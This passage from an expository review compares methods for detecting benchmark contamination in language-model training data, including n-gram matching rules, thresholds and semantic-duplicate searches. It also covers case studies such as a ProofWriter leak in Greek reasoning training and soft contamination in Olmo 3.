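*MixtureVitae* takes a simpler approach and deletes stop words such as "you", "a" and "to" before making the 13-grams. This shortens the horse-to-water saying to about five words (lead, horse, water, make, drink) and the 24-word saying about giving a man a fish to about ten. Both are then too short to fill a 13-word window, so neither can cause a match by itself. Unlike Decon's weights, this works even when only one benchmark item contains the saying.

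The drawback is that the program misses copies of short questions. The ferry question has only nine or ten words left, so the program would not find even an exact copy. Deleting the 13-grams that a test shares with its own training split causes a similar problem, because the program can no longer find copies of a test question that appears in both splits.

It flags a document only if at least three distinct 13-grams match and they make up at least 0.1% of the document's 13-grams. Because the percentage is measured against the training document rather than the benchmark item, the rule avoids flagging books that happen to contain one quotation, but it can also miss a leaked item. A book with 100,000 distinct 13-grams needs 100 matches to be flagged, and a copied question with 40 words left after the deletion supplies only 28.

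The search covered 346 million documents. It flagged 341,554 for HumanEval and 303,558 for MBPP, another test of short Python programs, but only 230 for GSM8K. *MixtureVitae* attributes the code matches to common programming snippets and calls them "source overlap". It does not report inspecting the matched files, but the numbers support this explanation. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which makes about 2,000 flagged documents per problem, and common snippets are a more likely cause than 2,000 copies of every problem. The 30,144 documents flagged for BoolQ may contain its passages, since those come from Wikipedia, the largest single source in the collection.

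The developers then checked whether the overlap had raised their model's scores. They removed every test item with at least one matching 13-gram, which cut MBPP from 500 items to 331. The model scored 38% on both versions. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, its score rose from 19% to 23%, but models trained on nine other collections also improved, so the removed items were probably harder. *MixtureVitae* concludes that leakage did not produce the model's results in mathematics and code. This is plausible, but the evidence does not fully support it, because the reduced test would still contain any reworded items.

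As a second check, the developers retrained without three parts of the collection that contained 90% of the documents flagged for MMLU, and the MMLU score hardly changed. This is better evidence that those documents had not raised the score, whether or not they contained leaks.

### Equal weights and fixed thresholds

Infini-gram mini, the search program of Xu and colleagues, gives every 50-character string the same weight. In both the proverb question and the ferry question, 3 of the 5 strings match (ignoring punctuation), so each question scores 60% and counts as suspicious, the label for scores between 20% and 80%. Someone can examine the doubtful cases in this wide band, whereas a single threshold would force a decision on them.

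The table compares the four programs.

| Program | What it compares | Treatment of common wording | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decon, from *Olmo 3* | 5 tokens | Less weight if many benchmark items share it | 0.8 in the Python version |
| Modified Decon, from *K2-Horizon* | 8 tokens in questions | The same | 0.85 |
| *MixtureVitae* | 13 words after removing stop words | Deletes stop words, boilerplate and phrases from the training split | 3 matches and 0.1% of the document |
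| Infini-gram mini, from Xu and colleagues | 50 characters | None | 20% suspicious, 80% dirty |

These differences make published rates hard to compare. Xu and colleagues report that up to 40% of SQuAD items are dirty, but those matches are on the Wikipedia passages, and Decon would score most of them far too low to flag. A later version of their paper gives a rate of up to 74.2% for GSM8K, where the search uses the question. That figure is much more likely to reflect leakage.

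### The cost of each error

A developer usually loses little by removing harmless documents. In *K2-Horizon*, at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset matched, so the loss would have been tiny even if every match had been a false positive.

Removing matching text matters more when that text is useful practice. The Olmo 3 developers removed matches with every part of a benchmark, including its training questions, because they sometimes use those for evaluation too. For DROP, they deleted more than 60,000 training examples, and the resulting model scored substantially lower on DROP than one trained on the uncleaned text. *Olmo 3* acknowledges that the cleaning may have prevented memorisation or removed legitimate practice, and the comparison cannot show which.

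A leak that stays in the training text can matter even if it occurs only once. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes models trained on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of the MATH benchmark, and a single copy of the test set was enough to lower their prediction error. But the effect on scores varies. Decon found that all of GSM8K had leaked into the Olmo 3 data, yet the model did better on GSM8K after the leaked copies were removed. The Olmo 3 developers repeat an explanation from the developers of another model, Marin 32B, that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

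Giving common phrases less weight makes it easier to miss a leaked question that is written in ordinary words and has been edited. Suppose a word problem has 20 5-grams and a teacher replaces an unusual name in the middle, so five of them no longer match. Plain overlap is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. If the other 15 are stock phrases that each occur in 100 of 100,000 benchmark items, they weigh 3 each, while the five with the name weigh 5 each. Weighted overlap is then 45 ÷ 70, or 64%. This leak resembles the proverb question scored with web counts, because in both cases the common words match and the rare ones do not. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the page about managing staff.

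The Olmo 3 developers chose their threshold by reading matches, and Decon has a command that displays them by benchmark and score. Reading them is most useful near the threshold. About 25,000 of K2-Horizon's matches scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and one person could read a random sample of 300 in about five hours. Reading a second sample of 300 from just below 0.85 would show what kinds of leak the program had left in the training text.

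## When overlap from a shared source is real leakage

An evaluator who has seen proverbs, statutes and Wikipedia paragraphs cause false alarms may start to dismiss matches too quickly and miss a real leak. Evaluators can also miss a leak because their search didn't find the match.

### A test and a training set from the same pool

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe a case in which a shared source led to real leakage. They trained models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, and tested them on mathematics, common sense and logic. The logic items came from a Greek translation of ProofWriter, a collection of computer-generated exercises. Each exercise gives facts, rules and a statement, and the model has to decide whether the statement is true, false or unknown.

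Some of the training examples came from ProofWriter, which also supplied the logic test items. The program that assembled the training data checked the other sources for overlap with the tests but skipped ProofWriter, because the researchers assumed they were using it only for evaluation. A later search found that 175 of the 450 logic items (38.9%) shared a 13-gram with the training data, while no mathematics or commonsense item did. The search also flagged 782 of the 1,326 items (59%) in the full pool from which the researchers had drawn the 450. They removed all 782 and kept the other 544.

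A ProofWriter entry is a complete test item with its answer, so if the same entry is in both the training data and the test, the whole item has leaked. An invented example is "Anna is kind. Kind people are patient. Patient people are quiet. True, false or unknown: Anna is quiet." A shared Wikipedia passage also comes from a source used by both the test and the training data, but it normally contains no question.

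Some of the matches may be less direct, because ProofWriter attaches several statements to each set of facts and rules. A training example might pair the test item's facts and rules with a different statement, such as "Anna is patient." As defined here, that is only a shared source passage. It still helps a model more than a Wikipedia paragraph would, because the training examples include worked reasoning, and the step from "kind" to "patient" is half of the test item's solution. Computer-generated exercises also repeat stock wording, so a few matches could be accidental.

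The scores suggest that many of the flagged items had leaked. Removing them changed individual models' logic scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, whereas removing 175 of 450 items at random would typically change a score by about 2 points. If 38.9% of the items were flagged, a 22.2-point change means the model scored roughly 57 points higher on those items than on the rest (22.2 ÷ 0.389). The flagged items probably weren't just easier, because easier items should have helped every model, and one model's score changed by only 0.7 points.

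Random variation in training doesn't explain the changes either, even though one model's average score over the three subjects varied by 7.7 points when Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained it three times, changing only the random seed. Removing test items means rescoring the same model, not training it again. They conclude that some models had memorised more of the items than other models had. The best check would be to compare these changes with those of the original models, before any training on the pool.

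Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found a shared source that no search for matching words would reveal. They translated most of the GSM8K test into Greek with the same commercial model that had written their mathematics training examples. As a check, they kept 250 problems that people had translated.

| Model | Problems translated by people | Problems translated by the commercial model |
|---|---|---|
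| Original model | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| Trained on part of the reasoning examples | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Trained on all the reasoning examples | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Trained on reasoning and then on mixed examples | 87.6% | 90.4% |

The trained models had apparently adapted to the commercial model's Greek. No test item had leaked, but the machine-translated problems made training look more useful than it was.

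### Judging a matching rule by its effect on scores

The ProofWriter search found leaks the first time it was run. Searches miss other leaks because the matching rule is unsuitable. In November 2024, Singh and colleagues introduced the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM) to compare rules. It rates a rule as good if models do better on the items the rule flags.

They tested four rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models from 2023 (four sizes of Llama and three of Pythia). For each model and benchmark, they estimated the gain from overlap by comparing the overall and clean scores, as in the GPT-3 audit, and chose the threshold that gave the highest ratio of this gain to its standard error. The table shows how often the gain was statistically significant under each rule.

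| Rule | How the rule scores an item | Significant gains, out of 91 model and benchmark pairs |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram coverage | Share of the item's n-grams that match | 37 |
| Token coverage | Share of its tokens that lie in any match | 36 |
| Token coverage with extension | The same, with an option to skip over changed tokens | 33 |
| Longest match | Share of its tokens that lie in the single longest match | 54 |

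Only the longest-match rule found significant gains on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. On MMLU, it found significant gains for all seven models, while the other rules found them for two or three.

Singh and colleagues attribute this to coverage adding up unrelated fragments. Suppose a 100-token word problem contains five stock phrases of eight tokens each, all from different web pages. Its token coverage is 40%. Another 100-token problem has leaked in an edited form, with one run of 30 tokens unchanged, so its coverage is 30%. A coverage rule therefore ranks the harmless problem as more suspicious. If only the longest match counts, the harmless problem scores 8% and the leaked one 30%.

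The longest match did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, probably because it leaves out the shorter matches that can make a right answer look more probable.

### Short windows and rare matches

All four rules worked best with windows of 8 tokens. On PIQA, longer windows cut the largest Llama model's estimated gain from at least 10 points to about 4.

Singh and colleagues also tried ignoring n-grams that occurred fewer than 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the training text, because they expected a single occurrence to have little effect. The higher minimums either made no difference or excluded items on which the models did better. OpenAI's 10-document rule did the opposite and ignored common n-grams. A minimum count keeps stock phrases, which occur on thousands of pages, and discards a test item posted only once.

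A later experiment supports the finding about rare matches. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found that one copy of the MATH test set in the training data was enough to lower prediction error, and attributes the improvement to memorisation rather than better mathematics. Its models had at most 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in large models.

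The best thresholds in ConTAM were far below the 70% or 80% that some developers require. They were 10% to 12% of an item's tokens for GSM8K and 8% to 12% for MMLU. At those levels, a single match of eight tokens can flag a word problem.

### What a higher score cannot show

A GSM8K problem that Singh and colleagues discuss shows the risk of such low thresholds. It asks how many wheels Henry has left after assembling 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the training text mentions 84 cars and 73 motorcycles, so it cannot be a copy of the item. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not, and the researchers think the match is unlikely to be a false positive. But the larger models may have solved it because they are better at arithmetic.

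The measured gain from leakage can be large just because the flagged items are easy, as when the overlap search on GPT-3's anagram tasks flagged palindromes. Singh and colleagues estimate that leakage raised the largest Llama model's scores by 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Those figures are upper estimates unless the flagged and clean items are equally hard. One check would be to test a model trained on different text. If it also does better on the items flagged for Llama, those items are probably easier.

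Choosing the threshold with the highest ratio also makes chance findings more likely. When there is no real gain, a ratio above 2 occurs about 2.3% of the time. With ten independent thresholds, the chance that at least one ratio exceeds 2 would be 1 − 0.977¹⁰ = 21%. Real thresholds overlap heavily, so the true chance is lower, but the weaker results are still doubtful. Where the longest-match rule showed significant gains, its ratio averaged 2.3 for MBPP and 3.4 for GSM8K. All four rules benefited from choosing the threshold this way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single gain.

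Finding no gain in score does not rule out a leak. With the most lenient settings, the rules flagged up to about 90% of some mathematics and programming tests for Pythia, yet none showed a significant gain on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP. ConTAM counts these items as false positives, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some may be real leaks that the Pythia models were too weak to benefit from. A leaked item that a model would have solved anyway also adds nothing to the estimated gain.

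### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

None of these rules can find a completely reworded problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for semantic duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers built Decon. Semantic duplicates are training examples that would teach a model to solve a test item even if the wording is different. They call training on these examples soft contamination.

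They searched all the data for the final training stages and a 1% sample of the earlier text, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the training examples closest to each test item. Gemini 3 Flash then judged up to 100 candidates per item from each of five datasets, and a stronger Gemini model checked the pairs Flash had accepted.

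Every problem in MBPP and 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions, had at least one semantic duplicate. Removing every duplicate pair with a shared 13-gram would have eliminated only 6.09% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs. Together, all the cleaning methods the researchers tried would have removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs.

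The definition of a duplicate is broad, so these figures are not rates of leakage. The researchers had a language model sort 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 MBPP pairs by type:

| Relation of the training example to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Same problem, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same problem in another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
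| Opposite or more general problem | 9.6% | 26.7% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

As leakage is defined here, at most the first three rows count, and they make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Even some of those pairs are doubtful. One MBPP task is to write a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and its "equivalent" is a short function in another programming language, apparently C or C++. Any collection of code would include something similar. The code is also wrong, because those languages round 4/3 down to 1.

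One pair from the other rows has more in common than the wording suggests. The MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a string, and the training example asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same, and a well-known algorithm solves both. But recognising this is part of what a programming test might reasonably measure.

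The figure for MBPP is believable, because its problems are simple and about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The judges may have checked as many as 234,000 pairs, with up to 500 candidates for each of 468 problems. They confirmed 1,150, or 0.5% of that maximum. A false positive rate of 0.5% could produce that many pairs by mistake, and the researchers' hand-labelled sample of 190 pairs is too small to rule this out. They call their figures lower bounds because they searched only a sample of the earlier text and the first judge missed some duplicates. But false positives are also possible, so the true share could be above or below 76%.

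The search also found plain leaks. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, and the developers had reported Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score. They have since corrected the error. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the stage that used this training set, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. That stage also included training on many other tasks, so the copies may explain only part of the rise.

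### Training on duplicates

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with step-by-step answers from Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, contains murder mysteries that a program generated from logical outlines. The researchers made duplicates of these by writing new stories from the same outlines, sometimes changing details about the innocent suspect.

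| Benchmark | Before training | After exact copies (copied half / other half) | After semantic duplicates (duplicated half / other half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% |

The MuSR and ZebraLogic rows show the best-performing type of semantic duplicate. Training on semantic duplicates of half the MuSR items raised the score by 22 points on both that half and the other half. The model had therefore learned something about solving these mysteries in general, rather than only recalling particular cases. On ZebraLogic, duplicates hardly helped, and one type lowered the score by more than 8 points.

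Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related tests. The evidence that these gains are shallow is mixed. After training on MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3 did no better on True Detective, another test of solving mysteries. But it scored about 28% there before training, and guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. After training on MBPP duplicates, its score on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests it had learned something useful about programming.

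The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate examples closest to the test items and saw no substantial gain. For MuSR, however, the search had found no mysteries of the same kind among these examples. The comparison therefore cannot show whether training on new mysteries with new outlines would help as much as training on duplicates. If it would, duplication would not be the cause.

In a second experiment with less duplicate data, the researchers mixed 500 MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 test items, into 10,000 training examples and trained three models on the mixture for ten passes. On 125 other items that had no duplicates, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than models trained on clean examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the clean version's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

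Spiesberger and colleagues describe four duplicates per 10,000 examples as a natural rate, but they estimated it from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises of a kind that recurs often on the web. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, and duplicates of its long murder mysteries are probably rare. The experiment therefore shows what effect such a rate would have, but it doesn't establish what happened to Olmo 3's MuSR score.

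### Whether learning from similar problems is legitimate

People prepare for exams by solving similar problems, and that isn't usually considered cheating. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader form of this objection, that developers may no longer be trying to build models to handle unfamiliar problems and may instead want the training data to cover every common task. If a model is useful in practice, it may not matter that it learned from problems much like the ones it now solves.

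They accept this as a valid aim but give two replies. First, the usual interpretation of a test score assumes that the test is separate from the training data, so developers who abandon that separation should say so. Second, a model that perfectly fills the gaps between familiar problems may still fail on an unfamiliar one. They also say that, given their results, benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory.

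The first reply is persuasive, and accepting it doesn't mean treating every similar problem as a leak. An employer who wants a model to write short, routine functions can largely trust an MBPP score, because that work also resembles the training data. But the same score is poor evidence that the model could invent an algorithm. Singh and colleagues make a similar distinction for tests of knowledge. They count a copy of the question as contamination, but not other text that states the fact, because the model is supposed to learn from such text.

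Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers who want to claim their model has gained more than familiarity also report a second benchmark from the same field. If only the first score rises, the improvement may be shallow. They add that the model should already score well above chance on the second benchmark, which was not the case for True Detective in their own experiment.
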